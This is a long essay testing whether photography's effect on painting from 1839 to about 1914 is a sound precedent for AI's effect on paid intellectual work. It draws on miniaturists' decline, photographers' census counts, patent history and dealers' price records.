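# Photography and Painting as a Precedent for AI and Intellectual Work

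## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

The photography precedent is an argument from history about artificial intelligence. Photography became a public technique on 19 August 1839, when, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, two French academies heard a step-by-step account of the daguerreotype at a joint session. The daguerreotype was Louis Daguerre's process for fixing a camera's image on a silvered metal plate. Before that, anyone who wanted a picture of a face or a building needed someone to draw, paint or engrave it. Within twenty years, a Londoner could buy a photographic portrait in the street for a shilling. Painters went on painting, and museums now devote whole wings to their work from the decades that followed.

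Since 2022 many people have applied this history to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code or other work on request, having learned from large collections of existing work. They use it to reassure those who do intellectual work, which here means paid work whose product is text, images, code, proofs, analysis or advice. Emily Doucet, who thinks the comparison a bad one, puts it in a sentence in nothing new under the sun's *Photography as historical analogy* (2026), an issue of her newsletter: AI is good "because artists didn't stop making art after photography was introduced". A friendlier version, in *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), adds that photography caused painters to innovate, moving from realism to abstraction. Written out, the argument runs:

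1. From 1839 a machine took over realistic depiction, which had been painters' work.
2. Painting survived, and flourished.
3. AI is now taking over much of intellectual work.
4. So intellectual work will survive, and may flourish.

The first step is overstated. The trade in portrait miniatures (small painted likenesses, often on ivory) collapsed, but prices for new oil paintings rose for decades. The word "survived" is a bigger problem.

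### Four things that can survive

A task is one piece of work, such as catching a likeness or copying an inscription. In 1839 François Arago, an astronomer and deputy, argued that the French state should buy Daguerre's process. He told the Chamber that copying the hieroglyphs on Egypt's monuments by hand would need "scores of years and legions of artists", and that one man with a daguerreotype could do it. The critic Lady Elizabeth Eastlake reported the speech in *Photography* (1857). Arago's legions were hypothetical, and probably no government would ever have paid them. A task can pass to a machine without anyone losing a job if hardly anyone was paying for that task at the old price.

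An occupation is the bundle of tasks that someone is paid for, and it can outlast the loss of one of them. In April 1857 The Spectator reviewed an exhibition by the firm of Dickinson that included life-sized, full-length portraits in oil, some of them painted over enlarged photographs. The artist needed at most one or two short sittings, for the colour. The likeness came from the photograph, but the person who finished the canvas was still a portrait painter. Losing the same task hurt miniaturists much more, because likeness was most of what they sold. The reviewer wrote that their ranks were "already so conspicuously thinned".

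Another measure is the income of people already in the trade. Eastlake, in a line reprinted in PhotoQuotations' *Lady Elizabeth Eastlake (Elizabeth Rigby)*, compared ten self-styled artists who had scraped a living from inferior miniatures with ten times as many photographers. That is a large gain in jobs making likenesses, but the ten miniaturists gained only if they were among the hundred. Some artists did find work with the new studios. The Spectator's *Photographic Miniatures* (1846) mentions a M. Mansion, who coloured daguerreotypes for the photographer Antoine Claudet. For anyone who could not make such a move, employment in the trade thirty years later was irrelevant, because a working life is short compared with the history of a medium.

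Of the four, the medium, such as oil painting, survives most easily. It needs only a few practitioners, who may be amateurs. "Painting survived" would be true even if no painter earned any money from it.

That did not happen to painting, but it exposes a flaw in the argument. When people say that painting survived the camera, they usually mean that the medium survived, and their evidence is that great pictures came later. People who worry about intellectual work mean work they are paid for, so a conclusion about their livelihoods needs a premise about painters' livelihoods. "Displacement" is ambiguous in the same way. Here it means the loss of paid work to a new technique, and a claim of displacement is of little use unless it specifies whether a task, an occupation, a person's income or a whole medium is at stake.

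### Economic value and cultural value

"Flourished" also combines two kinds of value, economic and cultural. The economist David Throsby based his account of the arts on this distinction in *Economics and Culture* (2001), and he put it most briefly in *Submission on a National Cultural Policy 2022* (Throsby, 2022), a paper for the Australian government. He wrote that economic value can be expressed in money, while cultural value has many sides, among them aesthetic, symbolic, spiritual and historical worth, and "has no single unit of account". His definition of economic value includes what people would give through taxes or donations to support art they never go to see. For a question about jobs, a narrower sense is more useful: what people will pay for a thing, as measured by prices, incomes and employment. Cultural value is the worth that critics, institutions and practitioners find in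 a thing as art, knowledge or shared practice, whatever its price.

A painter may be praised by critics, shown in a public gallery and imitated by younger painters, yet be unable to sell a canvas. Her work has high cultural value and almost no economic value. The opposite case was common in the 1840s. People bought cheap painted portraits in quantity, but no critic mourned them, and The Spectator's critic described such a portrait as a "vulgar caricature of a resemblance" that had taken the sitter's time and patience as well as money. Throsby observed in *Heritage Economics* (2019) that some buildings likewise have great cultural value and little economic value, while for others the reverse is true.

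Some economists do not accept that economic and cultural value are separate. On the conventional view, anyone who values a picture will pay something for it, whatever the reason, so willingness to pay already includes the aesthetic judgement. Throsby replies that people may find it impossible or improper to put a sum on some of what they value, such as their cultural identity or a spiritual experience. Throsby and Zednik (2014) examined the question in *The Economic and Cultural Value of Paintings*, using a survey of consumers' reactions to a group of paintings. The critic Jonathan Neil (2014) reported in ArtReview that the two values were related but not "perfectly correlated". One survey about one group of pictures cannot show how much the two values usually differ, but it is evidence against using either as a substitute for the other.

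Cultural and economic value are not independent either. *Cultural and economic value* (Angelini and Castellani, 2019) models both as forming over time under the influence of the artist's fame and talent and of the price itself. If that is right, a trade that loses its buyers may in time lose some of its standing, and a high reputation may bring buyers back. So a finding that painting kept its cultural value after 1839 is only weak evidence about painters' incomes. The move from realism to abstraction is part of the history of cultural value and does not show which painters could earn a living.

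### What a painting was for in 1839

Buyers in 1839 might want a painting to preserve a likeness, to record a place, object or event, to decorate a room, or to display their rank. They might also value it as art, for its invention and feeling. One picture often served several of these purposes. A full-length portrait of a landowner, for example, preserved his likeness, displayed his rank and decorated a room.

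The camera competed directly with portrait painters almost at once in producing likenesses. In 1846 The Spectator's critic thought a daguerreotype was preferable to a poor, cheap portrait "under ordinary circumstances", but that photography would "never supersede portrait-painting of the highest class", because only an artist of genius could portray a sitter's intellectual character. Most paying sitters had only ever been able to afford the poorer kind of portrait.

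As a way of recording how things looked, photography competed strongly with painting in some subjects and weakly in others. Eastlake judged that no human skill could approach a photograph of rugged rock or a carved façade. Photography was weaker at landscapes and faces. The plates of the 1850s reacted quickly to blue and slowly to red, yellow and green, so lawns came out nearly black, blue eyes turned colourless and a bright complexion could appear as a dark stain. The sky also needed a shorter exposure than the land beneath it, so a photographer could seldom capture both clouds and trees.

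Photographs made poor decoration. They had no colour unless someone added it by hand, and they looked worse when enlarged. Eastlake called the life-sized photographic head an insult beside a Florentine fresco. Photographs were also cheap. She remarked that street photographers were making for servants, at a shilling, what no money could have bought for a Rothschild bride twenty years before. It seems fair to infer that something any servant could own was a poor way to display rank, and that a large painting still served that purpose.

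In 1857, Eastlake and the Spectator's reviewer both thought the line between photography and art was clear. Eastlake gave photography everything for which art had been "the means but not the end". The reviewer imagined a day when "all representation of mere fact" would go to the camera and painters would keep the work of imagination. Both were wrong at least about photography's side of the line. Photography Criticism CyberArchive's *Lady Elizabeth Eastlake (1809-1893)* points out that photographers went on to make pictures that few people today would refuse to call art. The reviewer also feared that all but the best oil portraits would be displaced, like the miniature, once painters learned to work over photographs. Well-informed contemporaries could see which tasks photography was taking over, but they were much worse at predicting what would happen to the occupations.

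The camera competed strongly with painting for likeness and for some kinds of record, but hardly at all for decoration or rank. The claim that "a machine took over what painters did" accurately describes what happened to miniaturists, but it is a poor description of what happened to history painters.

### How an analogy earns its conclusion

When we argue from analogy, we take two cases that are alike in certain respects and infer that a further feature of one also belongs to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls the familiar case the source and the new one the target. Here the source is painting after the camera, the target is intellectual work after AI, and the further feature is survival.

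Counting resemblances does not work as a way to judge such an argument, because a resemblance can be real and still have nothing to do with the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody concludes that congruent line segments do. Much of what people say about photography and AI relies on resemblances of this kind. AI alarms artists as photography once did, but alarm was not what kept painting alive, so alarm today is no evidence that anything else will survive.

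Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a stricter test in 1966. The property the two cases share must be causally connected, in the source case, to the outcome being inferred for the target. The target must also not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat by analogy with a flowing fluid. Conservation was central to how fluids flow, so on Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable when physicists found that heat is not conserved, however many similarities remained.

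Her causal requirement may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" studied in laboratories and guessed that lightning, too, would be attracted by pointed metal. He knew of no cause linking those properties to the attraction, but it was still a good argument. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, Paul Bartha (2009) therefore requires only a clear connection in the source that could generalize. The connection may be causal, statistical or even a mathematical proof, but the arguer has to state it, and there must be no critical difference that would stop it from holding in the target.

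Defenders of the photography argument cannot get much from this relaxation, because they have one machine and one art where Franklin had a strong correlation. Their reasoning is closer to what Aristotle called the argument from example, which draws a general rule from a single case and then applies it to another. Here the rule would be that a practice survives when a machine takes over a skill. But the same history contains a counterexample, since miniature painting faced the same machine in the same decades and collapsed. The arrival of a machine that could do the painter's job cannot have been what saved oil painting. If anything, it was a threat that oil painting withstood. The Stanford entry gives a parallel case, the inference from microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes to life on Mars. Both places are cold, but cold is bad for life, so the similarity counts against the conclusion.

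In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) of Google Research make the related complaint that historical comparisons for AI are usually vague about which property the comparison rests on. They separate structural consequences, which follow from how a technology operates, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. The printing press produced identical copies because of how it worked, but its part in splitting the Catholic Church depended on translators and the princes who protected them. They admit that the line between the two kinds of consequence is open to dispute.

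How soon London's miniaturists felt competition from photography depended partly on patent law. The chemistry was much the same in France and England, but France bought the daguerreotype and gave it away, while in England it was patented. By Eastlake's count from the London directory, Richard Beard alone supplied the whole city until 1847, and there were still only seven photographers in 1852. There were sixty-six by 1855, a rise she attributed to the end of the patent and the influence of the Photographic Society, and 147 by 1857. The true numbers were higher, because the directory left out street operators.

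The precedent can still show that a possibility deserves to be taken seriously, even if it can't support a prediction. Oil painting is a sufficient counterexample to the claim that a practice must die once a machine can do its central task. A forecast about paid intellectual work also requires knowing who lost work to the camera, what kept painting valuable to the people who bought and judged it, and whether the same cause is present with AI. Painting may have kept its value because buyers wanted things made by hand, or because there were more buyers with more money. Or the camera of the 1850s may have been too poor at colour and scale to do the rest of the painter's job, in which case the protection would last only until someone built a better machine.

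## Portrait painters and photographers, 1839 to 1870

Among painters, miniaturists had the most to lose from the camera. They worked in watercolour, at first on vellum and after about 1700 increasingly on ivory, and their customers wore the portraits, carried them in a pocket or gave them to friends. Outsiders could enter the trade. Samuel Finney, a disillusioned attorney, taught himself to paint on ivory in the 1740s and by his own account was soon good enough to charge three guineas a head, according to the V&A museum in London. In France the customers were at first noble and later included shopkeepers. Gisèle Freund, a photographer and historian, wrote in *Photography and Society* (chapter reprinted by The Charnel-House) that a French miniaturist could live on thirty to fifty portraits a year. At that rate a painter spent a week or more on each customer, so anyone who could produce a likeness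 in an afternoon was a threat.

### Cheap portraits before the camera

Faster ways of making portraits arrived long before photography. From the 1770s professional artists in Britain cut silhouettes, or "profiles", out of black paper. The V&A's *Portrait miniatures*, a guide to the miniature's rivals, puts a sitting at no more than five minutes, and the artist could easily make exact copies. Silhouettes were cheap at first, but customers wanted novelty, so by the 1790s artists were painting many of them, some on ivory or glass, and prices rose. Miniaturists also cut their costs. John Smart, a fashionable miniaturist, offered portraits on paper, which took less labour than ivory and let him work larger for less money.

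In France, the engraver Gilles-Louis Chrétien mechanised portrait drawing. He had given up his father's profession of court musician at Versailles in the hope of a better living, but found that he could not finish engraved portraits fast enough to cover his expenses. In 1786 he built the physiognotrace, a large, upright version of the pantograph, which is a frame of jointed rods for copying drawings. The operator of an ordinary pantograph moves a pointer along the lines of a drawing, and a pen attached to the frame repeats the movement on a blank sheet, at a larger or smaller scale. Chrétien replaced the pointer with an eyepiece. The operator sat on a stepladder behind the machine and followed the outline of the sitter's face through the eyepiece, while the pen drew it on paper. He then transferred the drawing to a metal plate and engraved it, so the sitter had to come only once.

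In July 1788, the physiognotrace operators in Paris advertised small portraits at three francs each. Customers had to order at least two and pay half in advance. A profile with hair and costume cost six francs and required the sitter to pose for one minute. A coloured one cost twelve francs and took three minutes. Chrétien's partner in Paris, Quenedey, was a miniaturist who soon left to open a rival business. Freund reports that other miniaturists and engravers took up the physiognotrace because their old work no longer supported them. The Salon, the official art exhibition in Paris, showed a hundred physiognotrace portraits in 1793. Three years later, they filled twelve rooms, with fifty in each.

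Freund's evidence supports the claim that the Parisian buyers who cared most about time and money began leaving miniaturists for the physiognotrace half a century before Daguerre, even though its profiles were stiff and flat. Her conclusion that it replaced the miniature seems too strong. She says herself that nobody seems to have used it in the French provinces, and London's miniaturists were still exhibiting hundreds of works a year when it went out of fashion around 1830.

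In London, miniatures lost prestige while they were still popular with the public. The Royal Academy had hung them in the Great Room, the focal point of its annual exhibition, but in 1793 it moved them to the rooms for lesser works on the floor below. Royal Academy Chronicle's *Henry Bone's Enamels and the Triumph of Skill* explains that academicians looked down on miniatures because they were small and fussily finished, and because so many amateurs painted them. So photography hastened a decline that was already well under way in Paris, but there is less sign that sales in London were falling before photography.

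### The fall at the Royal Academy

The usual evidence for the collapse of miniature painting in England is that the Royal Academy's annual exhibition included more than 300 miniatures in 1830 and 33 in 1870. These counts are repeated with little explanation of who made them or how. Peter Quennell's *The English Miniature* (1982), a review of a scholarly history with the same title, reports that some thirty artists showed over 200 miniatures at the Academy's seventieth exhibition, in the first year of Queen Victoria's reign. That figure is of the same order of magnitude as the 1830 count. If both counts covered the same kind of work, about a third of the miniatures may have disappeared from the exhibition before anyone in London could sit for a photograph.

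That is doubtful, because people used "miniature" loosely. In 1865 the South Kensington Museum (now the V&A) advertised for loans to an exhibition of miniatures. Owners offered so many kinds of small portrait that the organisers gave up on a strict definition and also accepted enamels, oils on copper and graphite drawings. They collected over 3,000 objects.

The Director's introduction to that exhibition's catalogue is the best contemporary evidence of the collapse. He wrote that miniature painting had "suddenly collapsed before the cheap mechanical processes of photography". He had a reason to put it strongly, because he hoped the exhibition might lead to a revival, but many of his readers were old enough to remember the trade and would have noticed if it were still flourishing.

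Historians disagree about when miniature painting declined. Anthony Lester, in *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting*, writes that miniatures were already rare at the Academy by the late 1850s, while Quennell writes that the art began to lose its popular appeal only in the 1860s. The Spectator's reviewer noticed in 1857 that there were fewer miniaturists, which supports the earlier date. The two accounts may also describe different things, because the public can remain fond of an art after it has stopped commissioning it. The crowds at South Kensington, for example, were looking at old miniatures.

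Photography alarmed portrait painters well before their trade declined. In 1843 the illustrator Theodor Hosemann drew a caricature that the photographic archive Luminous-Lint lists as *The photographer deprives the artist of his livelihood*. It includes a new model of portrait camera. About two years later the miniaturist Alfred Tidey showed his *Boy with White Mice* to Samuel Rogers, an elderly banker and poet known as a connoisseur. Rogers called it "better than Murillo" and urged him to continue in the same style. Tidey did not have the courage to tell him that nobody had offered to buy it. In his account of the meeting, Tidey blamed photography, which he wrote "was threatening to annihilate Miniature Painting as an art" at that time. Photography is an odd explanation in this case, because the picture was a scene from everyday life and customers who wanted a portrait of a relative would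 not have bought it anyway.

The Academy's numbers also leave out much of the trade. They count only works that the better miniaturists submitted and the Academy agreed to hang. The painters of cheap portraits, whom the daguerreotype threatened first, seldom exhibited there, and nobody recorded their sales.

### Fifty photographers in Marseille

Figures for earnings are even rarer, and the fullest set comes from Marseille. Freund writes that by 1850 the city had at most four or five miniaturists. Only two were well known enough to paint fifty portraits a year, and they earned just enough to support their families. Within a few years Marseille had nearly fifty photographers, most of whom mainly made portraits. Each sold about 1,200 pictures a year at 15 francs apiece.

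That comes to 18,000 francs a year for each photographer and 900,000 francs for all fifty, which Freund gives as nearly a million. She also says that a photograph cost a tenth as much as a painted portrait. If that holds for Marseille, a miniature cost about 150 francs, and the two busiest miniaturists each took in about 7,500 francs a year, less than half as much as the average photographer. All the miniaturists together must have made fewer than 250 portraits a year, compared with about 60,000 photographs. Total spending on portraits therefore rose many times over, even though the price fell by nine-tenths.

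Freund took these figures from a paper by someone she names only as Vidal. He presented it to the statistical society of Marseille on 15 November 1868, and the French photographic society printed it in its bulletin in 1871. He was very probably Léon Vidal, who is listed as secretary of the Marseille photographic society on the title page of his carbon-printing manual, *Traité pratique de photographie au charbon* (1877). According to Artvee's short biography, *Léon Vidal*, he was born in 1833 and held that office from 1860 to 1875.

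If this is the right man, he was about seventeen in 1850. He was describing the miniaturists eighteen years later, probably from other people's memories, and as an officer of the photographers' society he had an interest in presenting photography as a prosperous business. His account may still be accurate. His figures for how many photographers and miniaturists the city had are the most likely to be sound, because a local audience could have corrected them.

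The income figures are less certain. The 18,000 francs were takings, and a photographer had to pay for a studio, plates, chemicals and often assistants, while a miniaturist needed little more than ivory, paint and time. The gap in earnings was therefore smaller than the gap in sales. The number of pictures is also questionable. Marseille had roughly 200,000 inhabitants in the early 1850s, so 60,000 photographs a year would be one for every three or four of them, at 15 francs each. Perhaps the busy port brought in enough travellers, or perhaps Vidal counted several prints from one sitting, in which case an average price of 15 francs looks too high.

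Another problem is that the figures start in 1850, when the daguerreotype was already eleven years old. The four or five miniaturists were the ones still in business after a decade of competition, and the number working in 1839 is unknown. The figures are therefore a good guide to how much larger the new trade was than what was left of the old one, but not to how many miniaturists the camera put out of work.

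### Where the miniaturists went

Some portrait painters coloured photographs. Lady Eastlake wrote in 1857 that every photographic firm of any note employed artists to touch up, colour and finish its portraits (reprinted in Purple Motes' *rapid rise of commercial photography*). She understood that they earned "not less than 1 £ a day", which would be at least £300 for 300 working days a year. Bill Jay's *Women in Photography* (1982) equates £200 in the 1840s with six years' wages for an average semi-skilled worker, or about £33 a year. Even if both figures are rough, and Eastlake's was hearsay, a colourist at a leading firm was very well paid.

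Eastlake also explained why the work suited the weaker miniaturists. Many of them could mix and apply pleasing tints but had never learned to draw a head correctly. The camera now did the drawing, and she thought the results were far better than anything they had managed alone. For miniaturists who could draw, the same job was a step down. Lester finds it ironic that many miniaturists "were forced to make a living" by tinting black and white photographs. He and Eastlake may both be right about different groups of miniaturists.

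Hand-coloured photographs could look very much like painted miniatures. Eastlake described photographs on ivory, or imitation ivory, which artists coloured with the sitter in front of them. The Royal Collection Trust's catalogue calls *Princess Beatrice (1857-1944) later Princess Henry of Battenburg*, a portrait from the 1860s that is 2.6 centimetres high, a "miniature". It is watercolour over a photograph, from the studio of John Mayall, one of the firms Eastlake had named. So even the royal family, which could afford any painter it liked, sometimes bought painted photographs. Eastlake was writing about firms of some note, however, and the street photographers who sold portraits for a shilling could not have paid an artist a pound a day.

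Other miniaturists became photographers. Henry Collen won a silver medal at the Royal Academy in 1821 and later became Miniature Painter to Queen Victoria. He then took up the calotype, a process invented by the Englishman William Henry Fox Talbot that produced a paper negative from which the photographer could print many copies. Collen became the first professional calotypist in London. His royal patrons and reputation gave him an exceptional advantage, so his case is weak evidence of an obscure painter's chances.

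Painters had to compete with people from other trades for the new jobs, because a camera could catch a likeness, which had been the miniaturist's rarest skill. Richard Beard, who opened Britain's first commercial photographic studio, was a coal merchant and, as far as anyone knows, never touched a camera, as Steve Edwards notes in *The Making of English Photography* (2006). William Constable was 58 when he opened Brighton's first studio in 1841. A notice in the local press promised a correct likeness "without the tedium of sitting for hours to an artist". Ten years later Constable still listed "Flour Manufacturer" first as his occupation in the census, according to Spartacus Educational's *The History of Photography in Brighton*. Jay mentions bootblacks, ice cream vendors, hat-makers, blacksmiths and dentists who took photographs alongside their other trades.

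Many of the new jobs were also waged, whereas miniaturists had usually worked for themselves. A large studio divided the work between operators, who took the pictures, and printers, colourists and apprentices. In the 1860s a complaint from a photographic worker in Notting Hill reached *The Photographic News*, and the photographer William England took it as aimed at him. In his reply, which Edwards quotes, England said his staff worked seven and a half hours a day in winter, but when the days grew longer he required nine hours from the men and nine and a half from the boys, for no extra pay. The paper's editor thought low wages were unlikely while thoroughly skilled workmen were scarce.

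The rest presumably left for other work, retired or grew poor, and no one seems to have kept count. If all of the thirty or so miniaturists who exhibited at the Academy at the start of Victoria's reign had taken up the camera, they would have made up about one per cent of the photographers in England and Wales in 1861. There were more miniaturists than those who exhibited, but former miniaturists were probably still a small minority of photographers. These figures don't show whether most miniaturists or very few found work in photography, which is what matters for their livelihoods.

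Women had more to lose from photography than men. Royal Academy Chronicle records that miniatures made up 65 per cent of the portraits by women (twenty out of thirty-one) in the Academy's exhibition of about 1812, nearly double the proportion among portraits in general. Some of these women had reached the top of the trade, including Charlotte Jones, who was Miniature Painter to the Princess of Wales. It took time for women to gain equivalent positions in photography. Jay found only one woman among the photographers in the 1851 census, a Miss Wigley of Fleet Street. There were 168 in 1861 and 694 in 1871. These numbers leave out the most common way for women to enter photography, which was colouring photographs, because women who did this work would have been counted under other headings.

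By the end of the century most photographers were men, and women worked in the back rooms as colourists and finishers, according to The Johnston Collection's *Miniature Portraits*. Women had also largely replaced men among the remaining miniature painters. The art later partly recovered, but too late to help painters who had run out of sitters in the 1850s. In 1896 enthusiasts founded a Society of Miniature Painters, and its successor now shows around 700 works a year.

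### Patents and the price of permission

Daguerre had already patented the daguerreotype in England when France gave it away. According to Jay, England was the only country where anyone restricted it. Beard acquired the English patent. According to Michael Pritchard's *The development and growth of British photographic manufacturing and retailing 1839-1914* (2010), Beard also bought the rights to an improved American camera and supplied his licensees with equipment and materials.

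A licence to practise the daguerreotype process cost far more than the camera. Pritchard cites a London instrument maker's 1843 catalogue that listed a daguerreotype camera at just under £19, while Jay puts the cost of a licence at around £200. A coal merchant might have been able to afford that, but few struggling portrait painters could.

Talbot had patented the calotype, so photographers could not use it to avoid the problem. Even amateurs had to pay him, and he and his solicitors took photographers to court and closed studios. In 1852, under pressure from colleagues, he gave up his control except over portraits taken for profit. This did little for professional photographers, who mostly sold portraits.

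In 1851 Frederick Scott Archer published a better process, the collodion method, which used a glass plate with a sticky, light-sensitive coating. It gave a sharp negative from which a photographer could print copies, and Archer did not patent it. Talbot claimed that his calotype patent covered it anyway, and shut down several more photographers. Silvester Laroche, a French-Canadian with a London studio, was one of those who resisted. He won *Talbot v. Laroche* on 20 December 1854, which left him and other photographers free to use collodion without paying Talbot.

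Jay's account is somewhat heated. He calls Talbot's monopoly "unjust and absurd" and Laroche courageous, and writes that photography "instantly boomed" after the verdict. Readers can assess his census counts separately from these opinions. The counts cover England and Wales, although he calls the area Britain, and he compares them with American counts from a year earlier.

| Census | Photographers | Counted or quoted by |
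|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1851 | 51 | Jay |
| England and Wales, 1861 | 2,957 | Jay |
| England and Wales, 1861 | 2,366 | Karl Marx, in Edwards |
| England and Wales, 1871 | 4,715 | Jay |
| United States, 1850 | nearly 700 | Jay |
| United States, 1860 | 2,623 | Jay |
| United States, 1860 | 3,154 | Purple Motes |

By Jay's counts, the number of photographers in England and Wales grew 58-fold in ten years, while the American number grew less than fourfold. He concludes that the English trade had overtaken the American one by 1861. His conclusion depends on which American count is right. If America had 3,154 photographers in 1860, it was still ahead, and Marx's lower figure for England, from the same 1861 census, would widen its lead. The historian Helmut Gernsheim published slightly higher numbers than Jay's for both countries without giving a source. Nobody has explained all the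 differences, but the categories changed between censuses. The American census listed only daguerreotypists in 1850, then listed daguerreotypists and photographers separately in 1860.

Adjusting for population makes the comparison more robust. Around 1850 England and Wales had about 18 million people and the United States about 23 million, which gives about three photographers per million in England and Wales and thirty per million in America. America had between 84 and 100 per million in 1860, and England and Wales had between 118 and 147 by 1861. Whichever counts are used, England and Wales went from a tenth of the American number per person to somewhat above it.

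The 1851 count of 51 photographers is the least reliable figure. If a census clerk had listed Constable under the flour trade that year, the count would have fallen by two per cent, whereas the same mistake in 1861 would hardly have mattered. If the true number in 1851 was 150, growth over the decade was about twentyfold, still several times the American rate. However, both censuses missed part-time photographers, and Jay also warns that some of the people listed as photographers may have been other studio workers.

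### What the patents delayed

Jay attributes the English boom to the end of the patents. Pritchard puts more weight on technology, arguing that the new processes of the early 1850s released an existing demand for portraits. English evidence alone cannot settle the disagreement, because collodion arrived in 1851 and became free to use at the end of 1854, between two censuses.

America is a partial test because photographers there had been free to use the daguerreotype from the beginning and also acquired the new processes in the 1850s. If the number of photographers in England had increased only at the American rate, there would have been about 200 in 1861 instead of nearly 3,000. Much of the difference seems to be the English trade catching up after years of restriction. The daguerreotype was expensive and could not be used to make prints, but it still supported hundreds of photographers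 in America in 1850, where nobody charged for permission to use it.

Marseille, however, fits Pritchard's explanation better than Jay's. France had no patent on the daguerreotype, yet in Freund's account the city's fifty photographers appeared only after 1850. Eleven years of free access had apparently not been enough, and a better process probably made the difference, though Freund's "within a few years" is too vague to be strong evidence. Most likely, patents restricted the English trade through the 1840s, and when they ended, English photographers adopted a process that was also expanding the trade in other countries. No one has good enough figures to determine how much each cause contributed to the boom.

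Once the restrictions had gone, the number of photographers in England and Wales grew much more slowly, by a factor of 1.6 between 1861 and 1871. This surprised Jay, because those were the years of the carte de visite, a small portrait on card that sold in huge numbers. Output per studio probably rose faster than the number of photographers. Edwards quotes a writer of the time who counted at least thirty-five photographers in Regent Street alone, and who thought that one fashionable studio held negatives of as many people as lived in a large country town. After the first rush, jobs making portraits no longer grew in proportion to the market for them.

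The patents had mixed effects on miniaturists. According to Freund, the French miniature had almost disappeared by 1850, whereas in 1865 the Director of the South Kensington Museum could still describe the English collapse as sudden. Other factors, including England's stronger tradition of miniature painting and the earlier success of the physiognotrace in Paris, may explain part of this gap. But it is at least plausible that Beard and Talbot unintentionally gave English miniaturists several extra years of business by making photographs scarce.

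The same patents made it harder for miniaturists to become photographers. In the 1840s a painter in Paris or New York could buy a camera and set up as a daguerreotypist, but one in London also had to pay £200 for a licence or find work in a licensed studio. Once photographers no longer needed a licence, thousands of people with no training in art could enter the trade at the same time, and miniaturists who had waited for the fee to fall had to compete with them.

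## Prices and styles of oil painting after the camera, 1840 to 1914

The most successful oil painters grew rich while miniaturists were losing their sitters. Jensen (2022) found in *The rise and fall and rise again of the contemporary art market* that many painters got higher prices between 1860 and 1890 than living artists would get again until the 1960s. The boom began two decades after Daguerre's process became public and coincided with the craze for cheap photographic portraits. So much spending on new paintings is hard to reconcile with the view that oil painters lost their paid work to the camera.

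### Two dealers' stock books

Historians of the art market usually rely on auction prices, because dealers keep theirs secret. Auction prices are a poor guide to what painters earned, since the seller is often a collector or a dealer. Robert Jensen, an art historian at the University of Kentucky, used the stock books of two large galleries, Goupil in Paris and Knoedler in New York. The Getty Research Institute has transcribed more than 44,000 entries from Goupil's books and more than 33,000 from Knoedler's. The entries often list who bought a picture, when, and for how much.

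Jensen studied only expensive sales. His lowest threshold was $1,000 in 1865 dollars (3,324 francs), roughly a year's income for an unskilled American worker, and he adjusted it for consumer prices in each later decade. He separated pictures by artists who were alive at the time of the sale from those by artists who had died within the previous thirty years, and classed artists dead for longer as Old Masters.

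In France between the 1860s and the 1880s, a new painting good enough for a museum cost about 20,000 francs, well below the top of the market. Vincent van Gogh's brother Theo, who managed a branch of the firm that succeeded Goupil, lived comfortably in Paris on about 12,000 francs a year. Vincent's friend Joseph Roulin, a postman, fed and housed a family of five on 1,620 francs a year.

High-priced pictures by living artists rose from 13 per cent of all Goupil's sales in the 1860s to 16 per cent in the 1870s, 22 per cent in the 1880s and 29 per cent in the 1890s. These sales were spread across many artists, and in the 1870s Goupil sold high-priced work by 215 living artists.

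Prices rose even for paintings with minute detail and a smooth finish that hid the brushwork, the qualities one would expect a camera to cheapen. Goupil favoured this style, and Ernest Meissonier used it in small scenes of soldiers and of life in earlier centuries. Meissonier's average price rose from 17,575 francs in the 1860s to 37,423 in the 1870s and 52,083 in the 1880s. The average for Jules Breton, a less expensive painter of peasants, rose from 5,639 francs to 24,359 over the same period. In 1890 Alfred Chauchard, who owned a department store, paid 850,000 francs for Meissonier's *1814, Campaign of France*, the highest price paid for a living artist's work in the nineteenth century.

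So photography did not make realistic painting worthless. But painters and photographers seldom did the same job, so this does not show that painters outdid the camera. Napoleon fought his campaign of 1814 a quarter of a century before anyone could have photographed it. Goupil's other popular subjects included harems and Arab horsemen, which few of the gallery's customers had ever seen. The customers wanted invented scenes, in colour, that looked real, and a photographer in 1870 could supply only the realism.

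### The fall after 1890

Jensen describes the market for living artists as U-shaped. Prices were high from the 1860s to the 1890s, low between the two world wars, and high again from about 1960. Knoedler's records cover the fall in prices and the long low period that followed.

| Decade | Living artists with a high-priced sale at Knoedler | Share of all artists with such a sale | High-priced sales, living artists | High-priced sales, Old Masters |
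|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870s | 162 | 97% | 600 | 0 |
| 1880s | 230 | 92% | 1,404 | 1 |
| 1890s | 182 | 74% | 1,178 | 90 |
| 1900s | 99 | 42% | 1,012 | 322 |
| 1910s | 58 | 19% | 418 | 874 |
| 1920s | 39 | 11% | 128 | 1,123 |
| 1930s | 16 | 6% | 60 | 469 |
| 1940s | 15 | 6% | 67 | 500 |
| 1950s | 26 | 10% | 191 | 601 |

The proportion of high-priced artists who were alive fell from 74 per cent in the 1890s to 11 per cent in the 1920s. Living artists' share of high-priced sales fell further, from about 76 per cent to about 8 per cent.

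At Goupil, living artists' high-priced sales were still growing as a share of the gallery's business in the 1890s, which seems inconsistent with this. They grew partly because Jensen's threshold fell by a third in francs between the 1880s and the 1890s, in line with his adjustment for consumer prices, so more pictures cleared it. Living artists also fell from 81 per cent of the gallery's high-priced artists in the 1880s to 60 per cent in the 1890s, with dead artists making up the rest.

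The later recovery that completes the U is less well documented. Knoedler's sales had barely picked up by the 1950s, and for the following decade Jensen relies on individual cases. One is the abstract painter Mark Rothko, whose dealer sold his canvases for $300 to $500 in 1947. By 1969 they sold for as much as $40,000.

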